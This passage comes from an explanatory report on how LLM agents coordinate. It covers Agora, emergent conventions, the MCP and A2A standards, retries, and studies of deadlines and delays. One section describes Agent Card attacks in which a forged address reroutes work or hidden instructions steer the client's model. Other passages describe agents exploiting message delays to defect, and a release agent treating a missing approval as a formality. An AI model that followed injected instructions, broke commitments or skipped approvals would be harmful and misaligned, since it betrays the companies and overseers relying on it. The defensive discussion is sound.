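In its first message, o3 built a small interface before either agent had acted, which counts against a simple version of the claim that improvisation leaves interfaces unbuilt. But the next pair of agents has to build one again, and success depends on who speaks first. Davidson and colleagues argue that flexible conversation is unavoidable because nobody can define a protocol for every situation or force other companies' agents to use it. That is a good argument against relying on fixed protocols alone, but a much weaker one against settling simple matters in advance, such as whether the row comes first.

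### Protocols that agents write for themselves

Agents could keep a good arrangement instead of reinventing it. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro et al., 2024) presents Agora, a "meta-protocol" designed for this purpose. A meta-protocol is a set of rules by which agents create and use other protocols.

Suppose the shop's agent buys delivery slots from a courier company's agent. Under Agora, their exchange could develop like this:

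1. The shop's agent asks for a slot in plain language, and the courier's agent uses its language model to interpret the request and reply.
2. As such requests become frequent, the two agents negotiate a Protocol Document. This text specifies the form of a request and a reply and what each part means.
3. Each agent stores the document and writes a routine, an ordinary program that follows it.
4. Later requests refer to the document by its hash, a short code calculated from the text. The routines handle these requests without calling a language model.
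5. If the shop has an unusual request, such as moving a piano, its agent returns to plain language.

The hash guards against one kind of stale information, where the agents mistake two versions of the document for the same agreement. If either agent changes a word, the hash changes too. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes the overall effect as a gradual move from free dialogue to fully specified exchanges.

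The saving depends on how often a request recurs. Suppose a plain-language exchange costs 1 cent, the routine costs almost nothing to run, and negotiating the document and writing the routines costs 20 cents. The protocol pays for itself after 20 requests. Improvising is cheaper for a task the agents do only twice.

In a demonstration with 100 agents, Agora cost one fifth as much as communicating only in plain language. This comparison doesn't show that protocols negotiated by agents are as good as those written by people. Removing the language model from routine exchanges also carries a risk. If the protocol document doesn't make clear whether a delivery time is local, the two agents' routines can process the time differently in thousands of exchanges without any model reading the messages.

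Agora shows that agents that start by improvising can still build an interface. They discover which exchanges recur, then write an interface for them. This works because both agents already support Agora, which gives them a place to keep the interface document and a way to refer to it. Without such an arrangement, two agents could still negotiate a format in conversation, but they might not have it in their next session.

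### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Agents can also arrive at a common rule without negotiating one. Ashery and colleagues (2024) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Agents meet in pairs and each chooses a name from a list. They gain points if their choices match and lose points if they don't. Each agent can see the choices and results from its recent rounds, but cannot see the whole population.

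A shared name emerges because an agent that has recently scored with "M" is more likely to choose "M" again, which makes "M" a better choice for the next agent it meets. Populations of agents running on Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, repeatedly reached agreement this way under various settings.

The winning name wasn't always a matter of luck. Populations settled on M over Q, X over Y, and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs for each pair. Between F and J the result was 24 to 16, which could easily be chance. When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A before they had played the game, and the populations tended to agree on A.

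A bias toward certain letters is harmless, but a similar bias matters more when the convention affects other people. Agents that settle by habit on who goes first, or on which field to leave blank, may converge on whatever their model is already biased toward instead of what serves their users best. This problem can't show up in a naming game, because every name works equally well once everyone uses it.

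The experiment also doesn't show that separate populations would agree with each other. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read the light in opposite ways, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. One company's agents could therefore develop a convention that works among themselves but fails when they first work with a supplier's agent.

### Rules that people and outsiders can read

The more freely agents make their own rules, the harder it can be for people to find out what those rules are. A developer can read and correct a locker-room agreement before the match. People can also read Agora's documents, but a large network may produce more of them than anyone has time to check. Conventions like those Ashery and colleagues observed are not written down, so a developer has to infer them from the agents' behaviour.

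Readable rules also help newcomers. A new courier's agent can adopt the shop's Protocol Document if it receives a copy, and it can use plain language until then. Without a document, it may have to learn the rules by trial and error. Published industry standards let developers build in compatibility before their agents interact, but updating a standard takes longer than a negotiation between two agents.

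Developers can combine these approaches by setting in advance only the rules that agents can't safely work out during the task. For two agents meeting for the first time, these include what to do when no convention exists and how to break a tie. The agents can then negotiate formats for their frequent exchanges and publish those formats where people and other agents can read them.

The Überlingen lesson also applies to negotiated rules. Suppose the shop's server agent and the courier's agent agree on a compact format for customer records that has no field for the database administrator's approval. Each routine follows the format correctly, but the records go out without the approval that company policy requires. A developer can prevent this by ranking company policy above anything the agents negotiate and having software check each new format against that policy before the first routine runs.

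## Interface standards: what MCP and A2A specify

Two agents can't negotiate a format until one can find the other, send it a message and recognise the reply. Agora's agents could do this because they all supported Agora from the start. The shop's agent and the courier's agent have different owners, so they need a published standard for these first steps.

The two main standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. With MCP, an agent chooses a tool, supplies the inputs and receives the result. With A2A, an agent describes a task and the other agent decides how to do it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) notes that the same agent usually needs both. For example, a courier's agent could accept a job from a shop's agent through A2A and then use MCP to call its own van-booking system.

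### Connecting an agent to tools

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. Granados (2026) explains that a model without tools can only list steps for a person to carry out, and it can't see the results. Under MCP, a program called an MCP server offers a set of tools and lists the inputs each one accepts. A shop's server might offer a tool that takes a customer number and returns an address. The agent's software requests the list of tools, picks one and sends the customer number.

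The latest version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, changes how a server keeps track of work between calls. Previously, the client (the agent's side) and the server first exchanged messages about their versions and abilities, and could then share a session. The new version removes both the opening exchange and the session, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the version and the client's abilities. A server that needs to remember something gives the client an identifier, called a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary input. For example, if an agent starts a bulk change of addresses, the server might return the handle "change-17", and every later call about that change would include it.

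Handles could make handoffs between agents easier. A predecessor can copy a handle into its handoff note, and the successor can continue the same change if the server allows it. If the note leaves out the handle, the successor may start a second change alongside the first.

The MCP project adds some functions as optional extensions. One covers long-running tasks, so MCP's role overlaps somewhat with A2A's. Another, still a draft in November 2026, covers file transfers. Before the draft, developers had to invent their own conventions for sending files to a tool, and so many asked for a common method that the project set up a working group. In this case, improvisation revealed which interface was missing and didn't prevent developers from starting to build it.

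The project has also decided to settle the contents of each new version earlier. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) schedules two versions a year, with the next planned for 30 March 2027. The project will stop accepting new features two and a half months before each release, so developers of MCP software libraries will know what to build well before the release date. Proposals that aren't ready will wait for a later release.

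### The agent languages of the 1990s

Researchers had designed standard languages for agents long before A2A. KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) appeared in the early 1990s, and FIPA (the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents) produced another later that decade. Both languages gave every message a type, such as "tell" or "request". FIPA defined these types by the sender's mental state. An agent could properly "inform" another of a fact only if it believed the fact and wanted the other agent to believe it too. Munindar Singh and other critics objected that nobody can observe what an agent believes or wants, or therefore tell whether it is following the standard.

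A2A avoids this problem by specifying less. A message has a sender and content, but no type that distinguishes a promise from a guess. "We'll collect on Friday" and "We can probably collect on Friday" both arrive as plain text, and the receiving agent has to judge whether the sender has made a commitment. A2A does provide a record of each task, so each agent can check the state the other has reported.

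### One task from start to finish

Suppose the shop's agent wants the courier's agent to arrange a Friday collection of 40 parcels. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the shop's agent the client and the courier's agent the remote agent. The rules that follow come from the specification as it stood in June 2026, three months after version 1.0 was released.

The shop's agent first reads the courier's Agent Card. Every remote agent must provide one, normally at a fixed location on its website. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, the optional features it supports, the addresses where it accepts requests, and the ways a client can prove its identity. The courier can also keep a more detailed card for clients that have proved their identity.

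The shop obtains its credentials, such as a password or key, outside A2A, perhaps when it opens an account with the courier. Its agent sends them with every request, and the courier's agent must check them each time.

Each request also carries the version of A2A that the client is using. If the courier's agent doesn't support that version, it must return an error. The agent must treat a missing version number as 0.3, which keeps older clients working.

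The shop's agent can now send its request:

```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-204",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Please collect 40 parcels from our warehouse on Friday."}
    ]
  }
}
```

The role marks the message as coming from the client, even though the client here is an agent, not a human. A part can also contain a file, a link to a file or structured data.

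The courier's agent can answer a simple question directly. For anything longer, it creates a task and gives it an ID, which the shop's agent includes in later messages about the job. A task can be in any of these states:

| State | Meaning | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | No |
| Working | The remote agent is processing it | No |
| Input required | The remote agent needs more information | No |
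| Authorization required | The remote agent needs a credential or an approval | No |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | Yes |
| Failed | The task has ended with an error | Yes |
| Canceled | The task has ended early because of a cancellation | Yes |
| Rejected | The remote agent has decided not to do the task | Yes |

A ninth value covers tasks whose state is unknown.

The specification is inconsistent about when the shop's agent gets its first reply. One passage requires the remote agent to reply immediately, while another requires it by default to wait until the task reaches a final state or needs something from the client. Ghumare describes waiting as the default and suspects it causes many of the timeouts developers report. A client can avoid the ambiguity by setting an option that requests an immediate reply.

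Suppose the courier's agent needs to know how heavy the parcels are. It changes the task's state to "input required" and attaches its question. The shop's agent answers with the same task ID, and the work continues.

If the job needs a larger, more expensive van, the courier's agent can change the task's state to "authorization required" and explain what it needs. The shop's agent can then obtain the approval, negotiate or refuse. If the shop's agent is working on a task for another agent, it can put that task into the same state and pass the request up the chain. Agents should normally send credentials outside the A2A messages, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them.

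This state covers about half of what Sun and colleagues include in a blocker. It indicates that the remote agent can't proceed, and the explanation identifies what is missing. A2A has no field for who may give the approval or what the agent may do in the meantime. According to Ghumare, it does forbid an agent from treating the state itself as permission, or from assuming that a credential it obtained during one interruption also covers later requests.

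When the booking is ready, the courier's agent returns it as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, which might be a file of shipping labels or a record of the van's arrival time. Results shouldn't travel in ordinary messages, because a client that loses its connection may miss some, and the remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history. Under the specification, agents therefore must not rely on messages to deliver critical information.

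That rule matters when another agent takes over the shop's side of the job. Suppose the courier's agent mentions in a message that its driver can't enter the yard before noon. The shop's new agent may never see the restriction if it reads only the task's record. The courier's agent should put it in the artifact, but A2A doesn't require that.

The shop's agent can follow the task by checking its state from time to time, by keeping a connection open for updates, or by registering an address where the courier's agent will send them. Updates over an open connection must arrive in the order they occurred. The courier's agent must try at least once to deliver each update to a registered address, but it may give up after repeated failures or deliver the same update twice.

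The shop's agent can also ask to cancel the task. The courier's agent will try, but A2A doesn't guarantee success. Repeating the request has the same effect as sending it once. The rules for cancellation don't require the courier's agent to undo what it has already done, so a van may still arrive for a cancelled task unless the two companies have agreed otherwise.

Once a task reaches a final state, it accepts no more messages. If the shop finds an error in the labels after the task is complete, its agent has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one.

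### Agreeing on what a task means

This exchange doesn't specify what "Friday" means. The van might come at any time of day, and the warehouse might close at four. A2A requires its own timestamps to use Coordinated Universal Time, but that rule doesn't apply to dates and times that agents write in their messages.

The Agent Card describes each skill in ordinary language, with a name, a description, tags and optional examples, so it doesn't settle such questions either. Ghumare notes that developers must still use a model or their own rules to decide which agent suits a task. MCP is stricter here because each tool lists the inputs it accepts, but a tool that accepts a field called "date" could still leave the time zone unspecified.

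Two companies can agree on a more precise format. In one of the specification's examples, a client requests a list of support tickets and attaches a schema that names the fields the reply should contain. The client puts the schema in the message's metadata, a free-form area for extra information, so the remote agent has to be set up to use it.

A2A has extensions for agreements that several companies might share. Each has a unique identifier, which should include a version, and agents list the extensions they support on their cards. Twilio, a communications company, wrote one that lets an agent advertise how quickly it responds. Google's *A2A Extensions* explains that Twilio uses it to choose agents for telephone conversations, where long pauses are a problem. According to the A2A Protocol documentation, extensions can also add new states to a task.

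An extension could give blockers the four fields that worked well in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but A2A's compatibility rules would let only the courier require it. The courier can mark an extension as required, and its agent must then return an error to any client that doesn't support it. But if the shop's agent requests an extension that the courier's agent doesn't support, the courier's agent should ignore the extension and carry on.

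Ignoring unknown additions is sensible when they are optional, because it lets old and new software work together, but ignoring a restriction is dangerous. For example, the shop's agent might use such an extension to tell the courier's agent not to collect any parcels until customs has cleared them all. If the courier's agent doesn't support the extension, it may drop the restriction and send the van. The shop's agent therefore has to check the courier's card first and withhold the task if the extension is missing.

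### Promises, results and liability

"Submitted" means only that the courier's agent has acknowledged the task. The agent may still reject it later if it decides it can't or won't go ahead. A task also has no standard deadline field. The shop's agent therefore can't safely cancel its other courier just because the new one has acknowledged the job. The two companies could agree on a stronger acknowledgement, such as an artifact that confirms the collection time.

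Companies that pay each other need firmer evidence of what they agreed. Google Cloud and PayPal are developing the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which works alongside A2A. A sample message in AP2's *A2A extension* contains the details of a purchase, a time stamp and the merchant's signature. A valid signature is evidence that the merchant agreed to the details and that nobody has changed them since. The law and any contract between the parties still determine whether the agreement binds the merchant.

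A2A also leaves the client to check the result. The remote agent itself sets the state to "completed", so the state shows only that the agent considers its work successful. In teams of coding agents, a shared folder helped because one agent could inspect the other's work. A2A, by contrast, is designed to let remote agents keep their memory, plans and tools private, which companies need when they work with outsiders. The shop's agent can inspect the labels it receives, but it can't check the courier's system to see whether a van has a driver.

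Google describes an extension that gives the client somewhat more evidence. An agent can record its steps, and if it calls a second agent that supports the extension, the record can include that agent's steps too. This record would help the shop find where a booking went wrong. But each agent reports its own steps, so a mistaken or dishonest agent can produce a misleading record.

A2A's rules for tasks also don't decide who pays if the van never comes. The Agent Card can name the company that provides the agent, but this field is optional. Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, in which each agent accepts liability for the work it delegates, would need a contract between the companies or an agreement on top of A2A.

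### How a retry can book two vans

A lost reply can lead two correctly working agents to do the same job twice:

1. The shop's agent sends message 204 to request a collection.
2. The courier's agent creates a task, books a van and sends its reply.
3. The connection fails before the reply arrives, so the shop's agent never receives the task ID.
4. The shop's agent assumes that the request failed and sends it again.
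5. The courier's agent creates a second task and books a second van.

A2A lets the courier's agent prevent this if the shop's agent uses the same message ID for its second attempt. The courier's agent can then recognise the duplicate and return the existing task, but the specification states only that agents "may" do this. A client that doesn't know how the remote agent handles duplicates can't safely repeat a request that books a van or spends money.

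Version 1.0 added an operation that lists a client's tasks, most recently updated first. The shop's agent can use it to look for the lost task before trying again. This will usually help, but the first request may still be in transit and create a task just after the agent has looked.

EMQX's *MQTT transport* sets out rules for sending A2A messages over MQTT, a messaging system common in connected devices, for which EMQX makes software. Under these rules, the client instead creates the task ID and includes it in the first request. The shop's agent would then have the ID even if it never received a reply, and could reuse it when retrying. The courier's agent would still have to check whether it already had a task with that ID. EMQX acknowledges that this departs from the core specification, in which the remote agent creates the ID.

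### From Google's launch to a shared foundation

In June 2025, two months after launching A2A, Google gave it to the Linux Foundation. The project's other founding members included AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. IBM had been developing a rival, the Agent Communication Protocol, and merged it into A2A that August. The project completed version 1.0 on 12 March 2026.

On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP. It also hosts AGENTS.md, a format for a software project's instructions to agents; goose, a program for running agents; and agentgateway, which manages traffic between agents and other systems. The foundation argues that competing companies will build on a standard more readily if none of them controls it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) makes the same argument and reports that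 widely used agent frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI support A2A.

The Linux Foundation announced more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation repeated the figure in August. Ghumare reports that the specification has roughly 25,000 stars on GitHub, where the project publishes its code. Neither figure measures use, and a star only shows that somebody bookmarked the page.

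Cloud companies have given A2A more substantial support by building it into products. Developers can run A2A agents on Google's and Amazon's cloud services, and Microsoft's cloud service lets agents accept A2A requests. In their announcements, both foundations report that companies use A2A in production, but neither states how many tasks agents complete through A2A or how many of those tasks pass between companies.

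### Whether different versions work together

Companies that have adopted A2A don't all use the same version. Version 1.0 replaced the single address on the Agent Card with a list, renamed every task state and changed how software identifies the parts of a message. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, warns that these changes break compatibility with older clients. A remote agent can serve both old and new clients by supporting both versions and listing each on its card.

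Software libraries adopted version 1.0 of A2A at different times. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support in its .NET agent framework on 28 April. The A2A project's JavaScript library reached version 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the specification. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, which documents the company's agents, still described version 0.3 in August.

Companies can also implement the same version differently. According to its documentation, the A2A interface from Corti, a healthcare AI company, treats a missing version number as 1.0, whereas the specification requires treating it as 0.3. A new client that omits the number may therefore work with Corti's agent but fail with others. An old client couldn't use Corti's interface under either rule, because the interface supports only 1.0. But instead of returning an error that identified the problem, as it would under the specification's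 rule, Corti's interface would try to read the old request as a new one.

Conformance tests can catch such differences. The A2A project offers a tool that checks an agent's card and messages, and a test kit that it runs against its own libraries, though Ghumare gives no results for either. The Model Context Protocol project reports that official libraries, including the one for Ruby, pass 100% of its conformance tests. This is good evidence that those libraries follow the rules the tests cover, but weaker evidence about the many servers and agents that other companies build with them. The results also come from the project itself, not an independent tester.

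A test can check that an agent uses the correct name for the "completed" state and sends its updates in the right order, but the agent can pass even when its work is wrong. Somebody has to check the result itself. For example, if the task was to send a van to a warehouse, they would have to ask the warehouse whether it came.

### Fake and misleading Agent Cards

The Agent Card is also a security risk, because it determines where the client sends its work. Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card but changes the address, so the shop's requests go to the attacker. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or examples. The client's model reads this text when it chooses an agent, and may follow the instructions.

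A digital signature helps against the first attack. The courier's software puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't matter, and signs it with a private key. The shop's software puts the card it receives into the same form and checks the signature with the courier's public key. If anyone has changed the address, the check fails. However, signatures are optional in A2A, and the specification recommends, but doesn't require, that clients check them.

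The shop also has to check that the key belongs to the courier, because an attacker can sign a fake card with its own key. A valid signature doesn't protect against the second attack if the company that signed the card wrote the harmful instructions. The shop's developers therefore need to treat the text on every card as untrusted and keep it from overriding the agent's own instructions.

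## Coordination when time is short

A2A has no standard field for a deadline, so the shop's agent has to write "before four o'clock" in its message and rely on the courier's agent to plan around it. Even when every agent has the deadline, a team may miss it, or meet it by leaving out something important. Time can run short for several reasons, and they cause different failures:

- **A deadline on the joint result.** The shop has announced its new address page for six o'clock. At half past five, the release agent can save time by skipping a check or by treating a missing approval as a formality, as happened with the vendor summary.
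- **Delay in messages.** The page agent asks the server agent about the address format, and the answer takes ten minutes. Until then, it has to wait or guess. Delay can also reward an agent for breaking an agreement, because its partner needs longer to notice and respond.
- **A world that changes while a model is thinking.** The release agent spends two minutes planning a safe release for a quiet site. Meanwhile a sale begins and traffic triples, so the plan is stale before the agent starts on it.

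### Negotiating against the clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract. One agent played the hiring manager and the other the candidate, and they had to agree on issues such as salary, bonus, holiday and start date. Each had a private table showing how much every option was worth to it. Their interests were opposed on some issues, but on others they wanted the same thing or could trade. The agents took turns writing a message and proposing a contract, and either could accept the other's latest proposal or walk away.

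Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time the model needed plus the time a person would take to speak it at 150 words a minute. The agents had no clock. In one condition they were told only the total time, at the start, and in the other they also saw the time remaining with every message.

With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time, pairs reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) without the countdown and in 97 of 300 (32%) with it. Offers were about equally generous with or without the countdown, but the odds that an agent accepted a given offer were more than six times higher with it. Many agents without the countdown seem to have kept bargaining over acceptable offers until time ran out.

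When the same model had a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, it closed 98% to 100% of deals. Pairs working against the clock exchanged about seven messages on average, so most had enough messages to reach a deal. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent with a message limit doesn't have to consider how long each message takes.

Sehgal and colleagues then tested other ways of presenting the deadline. They ran these tests in two batches, and results are comparable only within a batch. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

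| What the agents received | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1: total time, once | 40.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 |
| Batch 1: total time, every turn | 47.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Batch 1: countdown | 68.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Batch 2: total time, once | 43.3 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Batch 2: instruction to estimate the time left | 55.7 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Batch 2: countdown | 70.3 | 23.7 | 35.3 |

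Telling agents to track time themselves worked better than a countdown for one model, less well for another, and not at all for the third. In a separate test with GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a vague reminder at every turn to "act with urgency" produced more deals than stating the exact number of seconds left. Agents need to change their behaviour as a deadline approaches, and telling them how much time remains doesn't always get them to do so.

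These results concern joint action, since a deal requires both agents, but the agents had partly opposed interests. The shop's agents would have less reason to hold out for better terms. Only five of ten model configurations improved significantly with a countdown, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed hardly any deals in either condition. Sehgal and colleagues did not test people for comparison, and newer models may do better. Even so, a program can attach the remaining time to every message with very little overhead, and developers can test whether their own agents respond to it.

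One result in the study mainly concerns the speed of a single agent. Without a countdown, the small model Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals when it answered directly and none when it reasoned first. When reasoning, it produced about 2,500 tokens before each message, which left time for very few offers.

### Exploiting slow replies

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every second, each agent chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while an agent that defected against a cooperating partner earned 5. When an agent changed its choice, the change took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay.

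The delay increases the reward for defecting. Suppose the game pays out every second and the delay is five seconds. After one agent's defection takes effect, its partner's retaliation takes effect at least five seconds later. The defector earns 2 extra points per second until then, or at least 10 in total. With a delay of 20 seconds, it earns at least 40 extra points.

Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten one-minute games at each delay length, up to 20 seconds, with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximise their own reward, but didn't suggest exploiting the delay. Mutual cooperation in the last 20 seconds of the game was most common with no delay. It fell sharply with delays of 5 or 10 seconds, as agents more often defected against a cooperating partner. One agent decided that its partner's failure to retaliate "indicates patience and willingness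 to maintain mutual cooperation", and defected.

With delays of 15 or 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute this to slower retaliation, which left time for fewer cycles of defection and revenge. The same pattern appeared in a simple simulation where agents usually copied their partner's last move and, when they didn't, were more likely to defect the longer the delay. The recovery may also depend on the game being short. With a 20-second delay, a defection and the reply to it took 40 of the game's 60 seconds, and each agent's history covered only the last 15.

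The experiment shows how delay can damage cooperation between agents that pursue separate rewards. It doesn't show how much a fast agent gains from a slow one, because both agents always had the same delay. Every agent also had the same agreeable, careless and anxious personality, which probably affected how readily it defected and returned to cooperating.

A similar temptation can arise over a company's shared test server. Suppose an agent has promised to release the server at five o'clock, but a complaint takes 15 minutes to have any effect. The agent can keep the server until quarter past five without consequences. A lease that expires at five removes this advantage, because the software takes the server back without waiting for a complaint. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that operators should also monitor delays and move servers so that all agents have similar delays, though they didn't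 test this.

### A game that keeps moving

Most tests of AI agents pause the world while a model thinks. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared this turn-based play with real-time play in a shooting game. On the cooperative level, four agents collect coins while avoiding or destroying gun turrets. On another level, one agent does a similar task alone. In real time, the game advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds whether or not an agent has decided what to do, and a character without a new instruction stands still.

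The table shows scores between 0 and 1 for some of the models and for a simple rule-based program. The three figures in each cell are for turn-based play, 250-millisecond steps and 40-millisecond steps.

| Player | Typical response time | Four agents cooperating | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78, 0.13, 0.04 | 0.93, 0.22, 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.38, 0.16, 0.12 |
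| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24, 0.19, 0.08 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21, 0.18, 0.11 | 0.36, 0.31, 0.15 |
| Rule-based program | almost 0 s | 0.33, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that cooperation is particularly sensitive to delay. Their results support this only weakly, because delay also hurt agents working alone. Gemini's score fell by 0.74 in a team and by 0.77 alone. Gemini did lose a larger share of its original score in a team, but Gemma lost about two-thirds either way, and Qwen lost a smaller share in a team than alone. The four agents also couldn't communicate, so these scores mainly measure how quickly each agent can act.

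The low scores also combine two effects of slowness, inactivity and stale decisions. The game can advance about 80 steps of 40 milliseconds while Gemini prepares one answer. That answer controls one step, and the character then stands still until the next answer arrives. Shooting accuracy is better evidence of stale decisions because it counts only shots that an agent fired. Gemini's accuracy fell from 82% to 23%, probably because targets had moved by the time it shot.

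In a test more relevant to joint action, Wang and colleagues let one model control all four characters and see the game from each character's view. This improved scores in turn-based play, but responses took about 1.5 times as long. The advantage shrank with 250-millisecond steps and nearly disappeared or reversed with 40-millisecond steps. A central orchestrator may make a better plan than separate agents and still do worse if its plan arrives too late.

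Speed didn't decide who won, however. When four agents fought each other with 40-millisecond steps, Gemini had the slowest responses but still scored highest, at 0.54. The fastest model, Gemma 4 E4B, improved from 0.07 in turn-based play to only 0.11.

### Pauses as signals

Time can also carry information. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) uses a version of the card game *The Mind*. Two players hold cards from a deck numbered 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order without communicating. There are no turns, so a player plays its lowest card when the time seems right. They start with one card each and receive one more at every level, up to ten.

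Suppose the last card played was 20 and a player tends to wait half a second for each number in between. If that player holds 40, it will wait about ten seconds. After eight seconds of silence, its partner can infer that the player probably has no card below 36, and can play its own 35 with more confidence.

The researchers paired 150 people with programs that used different rules for waiting. The same programs played with ten language models and three computer-use agents, which operate the game on a screen as a person would. People and models generally did best with programs that drew conclusions from silence. The strongest language models did as well as people or better, but they answered text prompts in which time was simulated. The computer-use agents played in real time and could match people's success, but took much longer.

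People also learned from their partners. Their error rates fell between the first and last thirds of the game with both kinds of program that adjusted to the other player's pace, from 18.8% to 12.6% with one and from 14.6% to 10.7% with the other. GPT-6 Astra started with fewer errors and changed less, from 9.5% to 9.4% and from 10.0% to 7.2%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as limited adaptation. However, the model's drop from 10.0% to 7.2% was proportionally as large as people's, and it played only ten games with each program while people played 30. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people adapt than that this model doesn't.

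These results concern joint action, although each player's partner was a program and the game allowed no other communication. The text-based models' waiting times also changed when they had to make a decision every quarter of a second instead of every second, which suggests that their timing depended on the number of requests rather than the time elapsed. This weakness matters outside games too. If an agent must give up on a reply after five minutes, a program rather than the model should keep the time.

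### Plans with built-in waits

An agent doesn't have to guess how long to wait if the plan specifies what to wait for. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has one language model write a list of actions for each agent, including steps to wait for a teammate to reach a certain point or for an object to reach a certain condition. In the shop, the page agent's steps might be to build the page, wait for the server agent to put the new address format live, and then publish.

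A program checks these conditions continually without calling the language model, and a waiting agent doesn't hold up the others. The program also records which agents are waiting for which others. If it finds a loop, which means the agents are deadlocked, it requests a new plan. A small neural network detects when changes have made the rest of the plan outdated, and requests a new one only then.

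You et al. tested the system in the cooking game Overcooked by making agents drop items, scattering ingredients and moving agents elsewhere. On one layout, the fully trained system completed 94.1% of tasks with the detector for stale plans and 82.3% without it. The margins of error overlap, so the benefit could be smaller. Replanning at fixed short intervals reduced success to 23.5% because it kept interrupting partly complete plans. When nothing unexpected happened, the detector made no difference.

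In the battle game Honor of Kings, SyncPlan completed 86.3% of tasks using a model that You and colleagues had trained for the game, while a rival system completed 68.7%. When both systems used the same model without this training, SyncPlan's completion rate was only slightly higher, at 72.1% to 68.7%. Its clearer advantage was speed, as it took about a third as long as the rival.

The main experiments removed the detector but never the wait steps, so they can't show how much explicit synchronisation contributed. Searching for loops can also miss an agent that is stuck waiting. If the server agent crashes while the page agent is waiting for it, there is no loop to find because the server agent isn't waiting for anyone. Each wait step therefore needs a time limit, and the plan must specify what the agent should do when the limit expires.

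### A default action at the deadline

A fallback is the action a system takes when no answer arrives in time. For the shop's release, a sensible fallback is to leave the old page live, since the company can publish the new one later. Aircraft need a more active fallback, so TCAS issues its own instruction when there's no time to consult the controller.

Developers who use a fallback need to measure a model's answers differently. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied simulated laboratory decisions in which a model had to accept or reject a sample. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting a sample earned 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing it. If the answer arrived late, the system rejected the sample. An answer was therefore useful only if it arrived on time and differed from the fallback.

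Suppose answers improve on the fallback by 0.2 points on average and half arrive on time. A developer might expect an average gain of 0.1. But if the model takes longest on the cases where it helps most, on-time answers might gain 0.05 and late ones 0.35. The system then gains only half of 0.05, or 0.025. The overestimate is

share on time × share late × (average gain of late answers − average gain of on-time answers),

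which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

Barazandeh and colleagues found this pattern in 1,200 new decisions by Claude Haiku 5.5. When the model could reason first, 45% of its answers met the 2.1-second deadline. Those answers gained 0.051 points on average, while the late ones would have gained 0.251. After grouping similar cases, the researchers multiplied the on-time rate by the average gain across all answers, which predicted a gain of 0.047 per decision. The actual gain was 0.023, less than half the gain the same model achieved without reasoning.

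A repeat with 300 decisions confirmed the overestimate but not the ranking, because reasoning did slightly better. The result supports scoring the action the system actually takes, but doesn't show that fast answers are generally better. A runtime can also request a fast answer and a reasoned one at the same time, and use the reasoned one if it arrives in time. In a replay of earlier decisions, this slightly outperformed the better of the two methods at each deadline, but cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. A live test was inconclusive.

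These experiments concern one agent's decision at a time. In a team, other agents also need to know when an action was a fallback. If the release agent leaves the old page live because an answer was late, and doesn't tell the page agent why, the page agent might conclude that somebody had examined the new page and rejected it.

Agents that never communicate can still delay one another by sharing a server. Barazandeh and colleagues sent requests to the small model Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor. When they increased simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the processor's total output tripled, but the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, a decline that an operator monitoring only total output would have missed.

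### A queue for human approval

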